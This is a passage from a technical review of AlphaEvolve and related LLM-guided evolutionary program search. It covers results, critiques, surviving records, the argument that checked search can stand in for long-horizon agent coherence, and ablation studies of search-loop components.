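Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They are not claiming that it can replace a researcher's sustained effort, but working through combinations of standard ideas is a large part of what researchers do.

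### The data-centre scheduler

AlphaEvolve's clearest practical success was in Google's data centres, where software called Borg decides which machine runs each job. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. Assigning jobs to machines resembles bin packing, except that every item has two sizes, processing power and memory.

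Starting from the rule that Google already used, AlphaEvolve found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each, the score is −3. If it would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory, the score falls to −5.25, although c + m is the same. The rule therefore avoids placements that use up one resource and leave the other idle.

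The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across all its data centres. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Borg applies it only to machines that can run the job, so a poor rule would waste capacity without causing failures. Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule over one based on deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it.

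An early version of AlphaEvolve found this rule, a single short function of the kind FunSearch could evolve, so the ability to rewrite whole files may have contributed little. A simulator whose scores proved reliable in real data centres made the result possible. The white paper also reports faster code for training Google's models, where the changes were harder to make by hand.

### Davis's second review

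Davis had been very doubtful about FunSearch, but he was more favourable in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, June 2025). He accepted that the range of problems showed the method could be useful beyond its original examples, and he found the engineering results impressive. He called the drop in the number of samples "remarkable and unexpected".

Davis's main complaint was about presentation. The team had published the statements of the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, but not of the 37 or more on which it didn't, saying they wanted to avoid clutter. They also didn't report how much human time the results took, how many set-ups they had tried or how much computing they had used. Without this information, readers could not tell how well AlphaEvolve would do on a new problem with its default settings. The second survey answered much of this five months later by listing AlphaEvolve's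 failures, and its finding about expert users suggests that Davis's questions were justified.

Davis also objected to the words used to promote the system. He thought the paper's title should have said "mathematical discovery" instead of "scientific discovery", and he called a *Nature* headline about a "general-purpose science AI" the exact opposite of the truth. He disputed the word "agent" too, which is reasonable because the models in AlphaEvolve answer one prompt at a time and a fixed loop determines what happens next.

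On the mathematics, he doubted that a method with 48 complex multiplications was of much use. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144. This was a fair criticism when he wrote it, but the rational version from Dumas and colleagues soon removed the problem. He also pointed out that methods with an exponent of about 2.37 already existed in theory, though they are useless in practice. AlphaEvolve's 2.792 looks even weaker now, because in October 2026 OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that method. In November the company argued in a preprint that no method can do better, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes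 that a computer has checked only part of that proof. AlphaEvolve contributed to the multiplication of small matrices and did little for the general theory.

Davis made one small factual error. He saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had written code in any language except Python, but Novikov and colleagues describe edits to a chip design in the hardware language Verilog and to code generated by a compiler.

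### Which records still stand

Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records have been beaten. The best evidence comes from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on open problems and can see one another's solutions and notes. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 problems taken from the AlphaEvolve work. By May 2026, agents on the site had set new records on 11 of them. On two of these, another system had already beaten AlphaEvolve.

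The AlphaEvolve scores that still stood on the site were for packing 26 circles into a square, spreading 282 charges over a sphere, placing 11 points in a triangle, and difference bases, a problem about sets of whole numbers. The list probably exaggerates how quickly AlphaEvolve's results become outdated, because the organisers chose problems that are quick to check and attract a lot of research. They also included some on which people had already done much better than AlphaEvolve. On one related to the prime number theorem, AlphaEvolve had scored 0.921, and agents on the site reached 0.995.

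| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Best known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices (fewer is better) | 49 | 48 | 48 (September) |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 (September) |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 (June) |
| 16 points in a plane, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower is better) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 (May) |
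| 11 points in a triangle of area 1, smallest triangle they form (larger is better) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 (May) |

Most of the later improvements are tiny, as many of AlphaEvolve's own were. The kissing number in dimension 11 is the exception. AlphaEvolve had added one sphere to the record, and the agents on EinsteinArena added 11 more, so AlphaEvolve's arrangement was at least 11 spheres short of the best possible. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) improved the record in 19 other dimensions in September and still gave 604 as the latest figure for dimension 11.

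The 48-multiplication scheme has lasted better. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reduced its rounding errors but not the number of multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) still used 48 multiplications in September. One recent version also needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings, whereas the textbook method needs 64 multiplications and only 48 additions. The new scheme is therefore more work when the matrix entries are ordinary numbers. It saves time only when the entries are themselves large matrix blocks, so that a multiplication takes much longer than an addition.

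## The argument that search can replace sustained reasoning

The program that found AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme was 15 edits away from its starting point, and no single model call had to plan all 15. The commentary *Deconstructing AlphaEvolve* concludes from results like this that the model only has to change code better than random mutation would, not understand algorithms better than people do, because the model proposes changes and the search loop selects which ones to keep. Older evolutionary methods struggled to write programs because a random change to code almost never produces a program that runs, let alone a better one.

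In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Long runs fail because unchecked errors pile up and the agent loses track of its reasons.
2. An evaluator removes bad steps as they occur.
3. The archive carries progress forward, so no model call needs to remember anything.
4. A series of steps that each score at least as well as the last can lead to a hard result.
5. Enough research has this form.

The conclusion is that AI can automate research without coherent agents. This follows from the last four premises alone. The first premise explains why anyone would want a substitute for a coherent agent.

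### Checked and unchecked steps

The argument is attractive because small error rates compound over a long project. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance that 500 unchecked steps all succeed is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Suppose a much weaker model improves the program only once in 50 tries, and the result needs 15 improvements. An evaluator scores each proposal, and the search loop discards the failures and tries again from the same program. Each improvement then takes 50 calls on average, so the result takes about 15 × 50 = 750 calls. Without the evaluator, the model would have to make 15 good changes in a row, and the chance of that is (1/50)^15, or about 3 in 10^26.

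The second comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking, because nobody would let such a weak model run unchecked. But checking does help, because the tries needed for each step add up, whereas without checks the steps' chances of success multiply. The model's quality still matters. At one improvement in 5,000 tries, the same 15 steps would take 75,000 calls, so being better than random mutation isn't enough if each call costs money.

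The waiting times can be added together only if each change raises the score by itself. Suppose three of the 15 changes raise the score only when all three are present, so a single proposal has to contain all of them. If each has an independent one in 50 chance of appearing in a proposal, that step takes an expected 50³ = 125,000 calls. The table also shows what happens if improvements get harder to find as the program gets better.

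| Illustrative case, 15 improvements needed | Expected model calls |
|---|---|
| One proposal in 50 always succeeds | 750 |
| The chance falls by a fifth after each success | about 5,500 |
| Three of the changes pay off only together | about 125,600 |
| The chance halves after each success | about 1.6 million |

### Do errors still pile up?

The 0.7% figure assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state both assumptions for calculations of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and they tested the first with a task that needs no planning. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model in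 this test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the constant-rate calculation is too optimistic for these models. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Removing the earlier turns from the context reduced the problem. Evolutionary search does something similar, since a typical prompt contains a few programs that scored well and leaves out most of the failures.

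However, models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. GPT-5 could execute 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate is constant, that is about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and the model would complete 500 steps without a mistake about 95% of the time. The steps involved adding small numbers, which is much easier than a step of research, so for research 95% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

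Evidence from more realistic tasks also points to a milder problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need. In February 2026 he changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In terms of the 50% horizon h, that curve is

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task. A value of k = 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower value means that the rate declines as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the formula gives a 0.1% chance of success for k = 1, about 6% for the agents and about 20% for people with the same horizon. These figures are rough, because METR's own curve fits the data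 slightly better and the two differ most for very long and very short tasks.

The first premise therefore described many models in 2025 well, but it is becoming less true. Faisal put the horizon of recent models at about one working week. This makes a substitute for coherence less necessary, though it doesn't show that search fails.

### What an evaluator can remove

Novikov and colleagues themselves argue for the second premise. They contrast AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, a Google system that expresses hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in ordinary language. AlphaEvolve works on code and scores it by running it. They write that this largely avoids the model's hallucinations, so AlphaEvolve can "carry on the evolution process for a large number of time steps". A model's error about a program does no lasting harm if the program scores badly when run.

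A very different experiment shows how far frequent checking can extend a run. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to separate model calls that saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

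1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in 100 to about one in a million. MAKER used k = 3 and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

Voting is in one respect a weaker check than an evaluator, because it works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, whereas an evaluator can pick out one good proposal among 50. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (following it). They gave every call the complete strategy, so their main experiment tested only execution. In their formula, the cost grows roughly as p^(−m) if each agent has to take m steps between votes, which is the same penalty as in the example of the three joint changes. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough steps.

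An evaluator also removes only the errors that lower the score. If it has a flaw like the missing fee in the engineer's measuring script, the search may favour routes on which that fee is large. Search still has an advantage here, because the evaluator is one program that people can inspect and test before the run, while an agent's errors may be anywhere in weeks of work. But the whole run then depends on how good the evaluator is.

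Removing bad steps doesn't produce good ones. *EliteTable* (2026), which used a language model to improve control programs over ten generations, notes that keeping the best programs guarantees only that the best recorded score can't fall. The search may keep several versions of the same idea and stay at a local optimum. In its experiments, however, typical candidate scores rose in all six tasks, and the selected winners' scores rose in five.

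### Progress without the reasons

The objection to the third premise is that an archive of code and scores records what worked but not why. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* rates methods on coherence (whether the reasons behind earlier attempts inform later decisions), flexibility (whether the system can freely run experiments and use tools), and persistence (whether it can continue for a long time without getting worse). The post rates evolutionary systems high on persistence and low on the other two, and gives Glia, the single agent, the opposite ratings. Developers of a competing system assigned these ratings, but their description of the missing information is fair for a search that stores only programs and scores.

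Knowing why an attempt failed can rule out a whole family of attempts, while a bad score rules out only one. Suppose there are 50 possible changes to a program and exactly one of them helps. A search that picks at random and keeps no record of failures needs 50 tries on average. A search that never repeats a failure needs 25.5, so a perfect record of what failed only about halves the number of tries. But if one failure reveals why 40 of the changes can't work, only ten remain, and the expected number of further tries drops to 5.5.

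One reply is that good code often contains enough of the reasoning to reconstruct it. FunSearch's researchers found a symmetry by reading an evolved function, and a model that reads a well-structured program can also see what the program is meant to do. The reasoning is harder to recover for failures, which often never appear in a prompt, and for promising ideas whose first versions scored badly. In the cloud-copying example, Engram could return to such an idea because an earlier agent had explained it in its notes.

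The other reply is to store more. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) keeps every program the model has proposed, including rejected ones, as possible inspiration for later calls. *ExpEvolve* (2026) goes further and tracks the ideas that each program uses. These additions probably improve search, but they also weaken the argument that coherence is unnecessary. Once the archive contains explanations and later calls use them to decide what to try, the system has a record of what was tried and why. Each call can still be short, but the system as a whole has much of the long-horizon coherence that search was supposed to replace.

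### When small improvements run out

The fourth premise is the least certain, because it depends on the shape of the problem. The 15 edits behind the matrix result support it, though the evaluator gave credit for partial progress, which helped. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 72,000 candidates from 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, bin packing and finding equations that fit data. The most successful runs made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space. Less successful runs jumped between distant ideas, with an occasional large gain followed by a long stall.

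Zhang and colleagues found that how often a run improved on its own best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. Part of this relationship is automatic, because every improvement raises the final score. They also used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and each run produced only 300 candidates. Their results show that small steps are a good way to use a short search on familiar problems, but not that small steps can reach a discovery that needs a different approach.

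There is also evidence that improvements shrink as a search advances. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) evolved programs that help software find the best sequence of actions for reaching a goal. In every type of planning problem, most of the gain came in the first five of 100 iterations. Yet the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later in all but one type, and at iteration 99 in one. FunSearch's search for a full-size admissible set also slowed near the end, with about 95% of the calls going to the last 75 lists. Whether the late part of a search is worth running depends on the price of a call and the value of the last small gain.

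A stalled search is harder to deal with than a slow one, but the two look the same from the scores alone. Jiang and colleagues note that existing systems usually run for a fixed number of iterations because they can't detect whether the population has reached a very good region or is stuck in a mediocre one. *PACEvolve* (2026) attributes many stalls to overcommitment to small refinements and backtracks in response. *ExpEvolve* tries to identify the ideas that a stalled search depends on. It then prompts the model with the information that this combination of ideas has stopped improving and has it consider whether another could do better. Some prompts also include the best program that uses those ideas next to programs that don't.

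*SMCEvolve* is designed to sometimes accept a worse program. If the score falls by d, the chance of acceptance is e^(−βd), where β sets how strict the search is and increases during the run. When βd = 1, the chance is 37%, and when βd = 10, it is about 0.005%. The search can therefore often get past a small drop in score, but rarely a large one. In a test on packing 21 circles, the full method scored 0.9993. It scored 0.9760 when it always chose the best program as the parent, and 0.9514 when it chose parents without regard to score. These are the best of three runs on one problem, but they suggest that the fourth premise is stricter than it needs to be, since some steps can score worse than the last.

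Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of model calls, which is the nearest thing to a theoretical defence of the premise. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

max(1/ε², 1/κ) × βΔ / (1 − ρ)

Here ε is the allowed error, κ is the share of the population that must stay useful each time selection gets stricter, β is the final strictness, and Δ is the range of possible scores. The important term is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly repeated edits lose their dependence on the program they started from. If ρ is 0.9, dividing by 1 − ρ multiplies the required computation by ten. If the search needs a rare combination of changes to leave its starting region, ρ may be 0.99999, which multiplies it by 100,000.

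The theorem therefore assumes that the model's edits can get from any program to the good ones, and uses ρ to represent how hard that is. Nobody knows ρ for a real research problem. The guarantee also applies to averages over the final population, not the best program in it, and the working system uses an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

The best reply to the example of three joint changes is that a capable model doesn't guess them independently. If it understands why they belong together, it can propose all three in one edit, and the chance of getting them all right may be closer to one in 100 than one in 125,000. AlphaEvolve's edits can change many parts of a program at once for this reason. This still takes reasoning, but only within one call. Search can then do without long-horizon coherence as long as each necessary set of joint changes fits into a call, and more of them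 will fit as models get better at single calls.

### The reasoning people do beforehand

In every example so far, people did important work before the search began. In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". People have to supply the evaluator and the starting program, and decide what kind of program to evolve. The researchers expected problems with symmetrical answers to suit short programs that build an object directly, and other problems to suit custom search programs. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them.

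Decisions like these took up the first weeks of the engineer's project in the cloud-copying example. FunSearch's greedy skeleton for cap sets, for instance, reflects a judgment that a good ordering of the points would be easier to find than the points themselves. Part of the sustained reasoning took place before the first model call, and the search used its results without repeating it.

People sometimes continue this work during and after a run. *ImprovEvolve* (2026), a search system tested on packing hexagons, got its best results after experts adjusted settings in the evolved programs. When the researchers asked a language model to make such adjustments instead, the edited program did worse than the original, partly because the changes suppressed the random exploration that the first stage needed. In another program, the model increased the noise when it should have reduced it, and the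 hexagons overlapped. The test was small and used a model from before most of 2026's progress, so a current model might do better. Human experts at Google also checked that AlphaEvolve's faster code for part of Google's language models was correct for all possible inputs.

Preparing a search can still take much less work than the search saves. Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into tiles that suit the company's chips. According to Novikov and colleagues, this took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. The rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%. Changing the tiles can't change the answer to the multiplication, so the evaluator only had to measure speed. The engineers had to know that tiling was worth improving, but they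 didn't have to find the rule themselves.

Human researchers also inherit problems and measuring tools, and their work still counts as a contribution. The objection is strongest against the fifth premise, because people choose problems that suit the method, so its successes reveal little about how much research has the right form. AlphaEvolve's developers say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work whose success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Coherent agents also struggle with such work, so even if the fifth premise is false, it doesn't follow that they can do what search can't.

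### Three strengths of the claim

The modest version of the argument is that search replaces coherence within a problem once someone has defined the problem and supplied an evaluator. The tiling rule is good evidence for this, because it would otherwise have taken months of skilled work. The 48-multiplication scheme is also good evidence. In both cases, no model call had to sustain a line of reasoning across the whole project. The claim holds for problems in which useful changes each improve the score on their own or can be made together in one call. On other problems, search takes more compute.

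A much more ambitious version of the argument is that search replaces coherence across a research programme. A programme includes deciding which problem to work on, noticing that a result has changed the question, and giving up on an approach that still produces small gains. With FunSearch, the researchers did this work. A second search above the first could treat research questions as candidates, but it would need a way to score them. If the value of a question becomes clear only after months of work, each evaluation takes months, and the search loses the quick trial and error that made 750 calls attractive.

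A sceptic could say that search moves coherence into the loop around the model rather than replacing it. This is partly right. The loop can run for thousands of steps towards one goal without drifting, its evaluator limits the build-up of errors, and its archive stores what worked. Although the loop doesn't keep the reasons for each attempt, it has most of the other things that long-horizon coherence means. But the sceptic's objection is partly about what to call coherent. If a simple loop around short model calls can supply the same ability, that matters a great deal to a forecaster who expects automation to wait until models can work alone for months. The sceptic would have a stronger case if long-running agents, given the same model, evaluator and budget, regularly solved problems on which the loop stalled.

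## Which parts of the search loop produce the gains

The results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could come from the number of attempts, building each attempt on earlier candidates, elaborate rules that keep the population varied, or the strength of the language model. What search can replace depends on which of these matters most. If the number of attempts were enough, a research system would need no memory. If building on earlier candidates matters, the archive of those candidates does part of what memory does for a researcher. If a stronger model could write the same programs in a few calls, the search loop matters less than it seems to. Researchers try to separate these causes with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and run it again.

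### Repeated tries and building on earlier candidates

Repeated independent attempts have diminishing returns. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. A loop that restarts from its best candidate can do better, because each success may raise the whole range of scores that later attempts are likely to get. How much better depends on whether good candidates tend to have better ones nearby.

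FunSearch's developers compared versions of the system on the task of finding the full-size admissible set in 15 dimensions. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the complete system found it in two of five runs. A version with one earlier program in the prompt instead of two found it in one of five. A version that always gave the model the original prompt never found it, and neither did a version with a single island, although the single-island version did find large sets.

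These success counts are weak evidence. If the single-island version were as good as the complete system, and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the complete system 22% of the time by chance. The average scores are more informative, and on that measure the developers identified two parts as critical: building on earlier programs, and the skeleton. Without the skeleton, a program had to output the whole ordered list itself.

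AlphaEvolve's developers ran a similar test on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs for each target. Results were clearly worse on both problems when they turned off evolution by giving the model the same starting program each time, and also when they left background information out of the prompt. They did not test removing only the islands or only MAP-Elites. Turning off evolution removed both the accumulated candidates and the population rules, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

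A fair comparison also has to count tokens, because evolutionary prompts are long and each attempt uses more tokens than a fresh request. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. An evolutionary attempt used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, on average nearly six times as many as an independent one. With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. The other three had advantages of 23% to 28%, all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. One apparent fivefold advantage disappeared when the researchers inspected the winning program, a scheduler that handled only three of 300 transactions.

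The percentages understate how useful evolution is for setting records. On packing 26 circles into a square, its lead over independent attempts was between 1% and 4%, but AlphaEvolve had beaten the previous record by only 0.07%, so a search that ends 4% short is far from a discovery. Independent attempts had almost stopped improving on most tasks by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds. Their results suggest that independent attempts often give a decent answer cheaply, but not that they usually give the best one.

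Independent attempts do occasionally set a record. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,600 independent attempts by an open model, gpt-oss-120b, at Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The best reached 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 (lower is better). Each attempt was a program that could run for up to ten minutes and improve its own construction, so a good deal of step-by-step progress still took place, but inside the programs instead of between model calls.

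### Islands, archives and other population rules

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of population rules in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They started with sequential best-of-N, which always alters the best candidate so far, and added features one at a time until they had rebuilt the search loops of two well-known systems, including OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. They compared 30 loops using four models, with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, on three tasks: circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and an inequality about functions. The resulting 12 model-problem pairs took more than 3.1 million model calls. Within each pair, every loop had the same number of calls per run: 1,600 for the two smallest models, 320 for the 20-billion-parameter model and 160 for the largest.

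The researchers ran each loop five times on each of the 12 pairs and compared its best score with the best of five runs drawn at random from a pool of 30 or 100 baseline runs. The most successful loop was one of the simplest, altering the best candidate 80% of the time and a random earlier candidate the other 20%. It beat the baseline on at least seven pairs in 91% of the random draws, with a p-value of 0.023.

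The smallest p-value would normally count as significant, but even if none of the 30 loops were better than the baseline, one or two should pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raises it to 0.678. After this correction, no loop was reliably better than sequential best-of-N. Full OpenEvolve-style loops, with islands, MAP-Elites and extra programs in the prompt, ranked lowest and won a majority of pairs in only 3% of the draws. Gupta and colleagues tested only whether loops were better than the baseline, so the low ranking does not prove that these features do harm.

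Sequential best-of-N also builds on earlier results, so the study casts doubt on islands and archives but not on the value of accumulating results. Population rules may still help in longer searches such as FunSearch's, where an island has time to develop an idea and get stuck on it. A run of 160 calls gives an island little chance to do either. The models were small by the standards of 2026, the three tasks were all mathematical, and five runs per pair could easily miss a modest benefit. Giving every loop the same number of calls, however, probably favoured the OpenEvolve-style loops, because their prompts are longer. All 30 loops also followed fixed rules, unlike *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which a persistent agent runs each island and decides what to try.

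Gupta and colleagues then used their recorded runs to simulate choosing a loop during the search. The best schedule started 12 runs with different loops, kept the leading five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. The cost is

0.25 × (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 5 full runs

which is the same as five complete runs of sequential best-of-N. The average score rose from 84.35% to 85.75%. Five different loops without pruning averaged 84.54%, so most of the improvement came from dropping weak runs early. But the improvement was very uneven. About 87% of it came from the Heilbronn problem, and most of that from the smallest model, while pruning did worse than the baseline on two of the 12 pairs. None of the strategies in the comparison pruned several runs of sequential best-of-N, so a single simple loop with pruning might have done just as well.

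Other studies also find that simple loops do well. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used a method that is essentially sequential best-of-N, with a 20-billion-parameter open model. In 14 rounds of 512 calls, the method packed 26 circles with radii summing to 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. On the minimum overlap problem, they also tried keeping several leading candidates, adding deliberately different ones, running 64 separate subpopulations and showing several programs in one prompt. None of these changes gave a significant advantage.

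Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, went further and removed selection by score. Their loop shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. They compared it with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with dozens of settings, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems at $20 per method and problem. The random-sample loop matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and independent attempts did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change. At this budget, all the methods fell well short of AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, with ShinkaEvolve reaching 402 and the simple methods 438.

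Some evidence supports showing the model several programs at once. When Jiang and colleagues ran SMCEvolve on circle packing, proposals passed its acceptance test much more often if the prompt included other programs besides the one to be changed. FunSearch also did better with two programs in the prompt than with one, including on cap sets in dimension 8. SMCEvolve's theoretical bound on model calls can't show which rules to use, because the bound's most important term depends on the model and the problem as much as on the loop.

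Small samples make all such comparisons unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks. On a cloud-copying task, EvoX ranked last when judged by a typical single run but first when judged by the best of 40. Developers often test a new population rule with one to three runs, so some reported improvements are probably luck.

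### Prompts and problem formulations

The way people set up a problem can matter more than the choice of loop. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with an inequality from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had improved its bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions and optimise them more easily. Every method, including independent attempts, then reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the one from the original search.

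Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests using circles of different sizes, putting larger ones near the centre and calling a particular optimisation library. All three runs with these hints reached the best result ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, compared with one of three runs without them. Beck and colleagues found that removing such hints made no difference to their best circle packing but worsened results on the minimum overlap problem. Both studies used very few runs, so the safest conclusion is that comparing two systems with different prompts is not a fair test of their search loops.

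A bad starting program can hold back every search loop. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, every method Beck and colleagues tried stopped at roughly 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched among numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may run into the millions. The score rose to 99% after the researchers removed that program, described the shape of the known solution in the prompt and switched to another model. They made these changes together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them, but the misleading program was probably partly responsible for the lower scores.

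### The strength of the model

FunSearch's developers also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. A hand-written procedure inserted, deleted or altered operations such as adding, finding a maximum or taking a logarithm. The developers tuned it so it could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best programs, and kept finding operations they had to add. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come within 240 lists of the full admissible set in 15 dimensions.

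The starting function had fallen 1,161 lists short, so selection and a good skeleton closed at most about four-fifths of the gap without a language model, and closing the rest required one. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, found no full-size set in five runs, but its sets were large enough to beat the earlier record for the growth rate of cap sets. Replacing random changes with a competent coding model therefore mattered more than replacing StarCoder with Codey, the model FunSearch normally used.

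For newer systems, model quality seems to matter more. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran their system on the minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better, with models of 8 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smaller model reached 0.380932, slightly worse than the best human result of 0.380927, and the larger one reached 0.380876. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's best score in 12 attempts without search strongly predicted its result with search, except on equation-finding tasks. However, models with similar starting ability could still get very different results.

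A good search loop can partly make up for a smaller model. *LEVI* (2026) argues that better search design can substitute for a larger one, and its redesigned loop needed far fewer samples than OpenEvolve. But OpenEvolve is not a very demanding baseline, given how OpenEvolve-style loops ranked against sequential best-of-N.

Better models also change the best way to use a budget. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) found that putting more thought into each candidate was more efficient than running more generations. This fits the earlier point that a capable model can make several joint changes in one call.

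### Updating the model during the search

All the loops so far leave the model's weights fixed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover instead trains the model while it works on the problem. At each of 50 steps, it picks eight earlier solutions, makes 64 attempts to improve each one, and scores all 512 results. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that attempts like the best ones become more likely. A run costs around $500.

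Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR))

where R is the attempt's score and β sets how much the best attempts dominate. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state, training makes an attempt more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2, and β is 3. Their weights are about 0.01, 0.14 and 2.85. Training for the average would leave the middle attempt alone, whereas TTT-Discover discourages it almost as strongly as the worst one.

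An ablation on one task separates the effect of this training from the effect of building on earlier solutions. The task was to write a fast program for an operation that the protein-folding system AlphaFold uses. The table gives the best running time in microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, with the same number of attempts in each case.

| | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts afresh | 5,352 | 5,274 |
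| Attempts build on earlier solutions | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions cut the programs' running time by 61% without any training. Training cut it by less than 2% when every attempt started from scratch, but by 42% when attempts built on earlier solutions. This is probably because a model that always starts from scratch rarely produces a very fast program, so it has few good examples to learn from. Only the combination of training and building on earlier solutions beat the best human entry, which ran in 1,371 microseconds.

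Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their method a special form of continual learning. The model improves from experience after its original training, and later attempts benefit from earlier ones even when the prompt doesn't mention them. But the method aims to find one excellent solution to one problem, not to make the model better at the next problem. It also needs a graded score.

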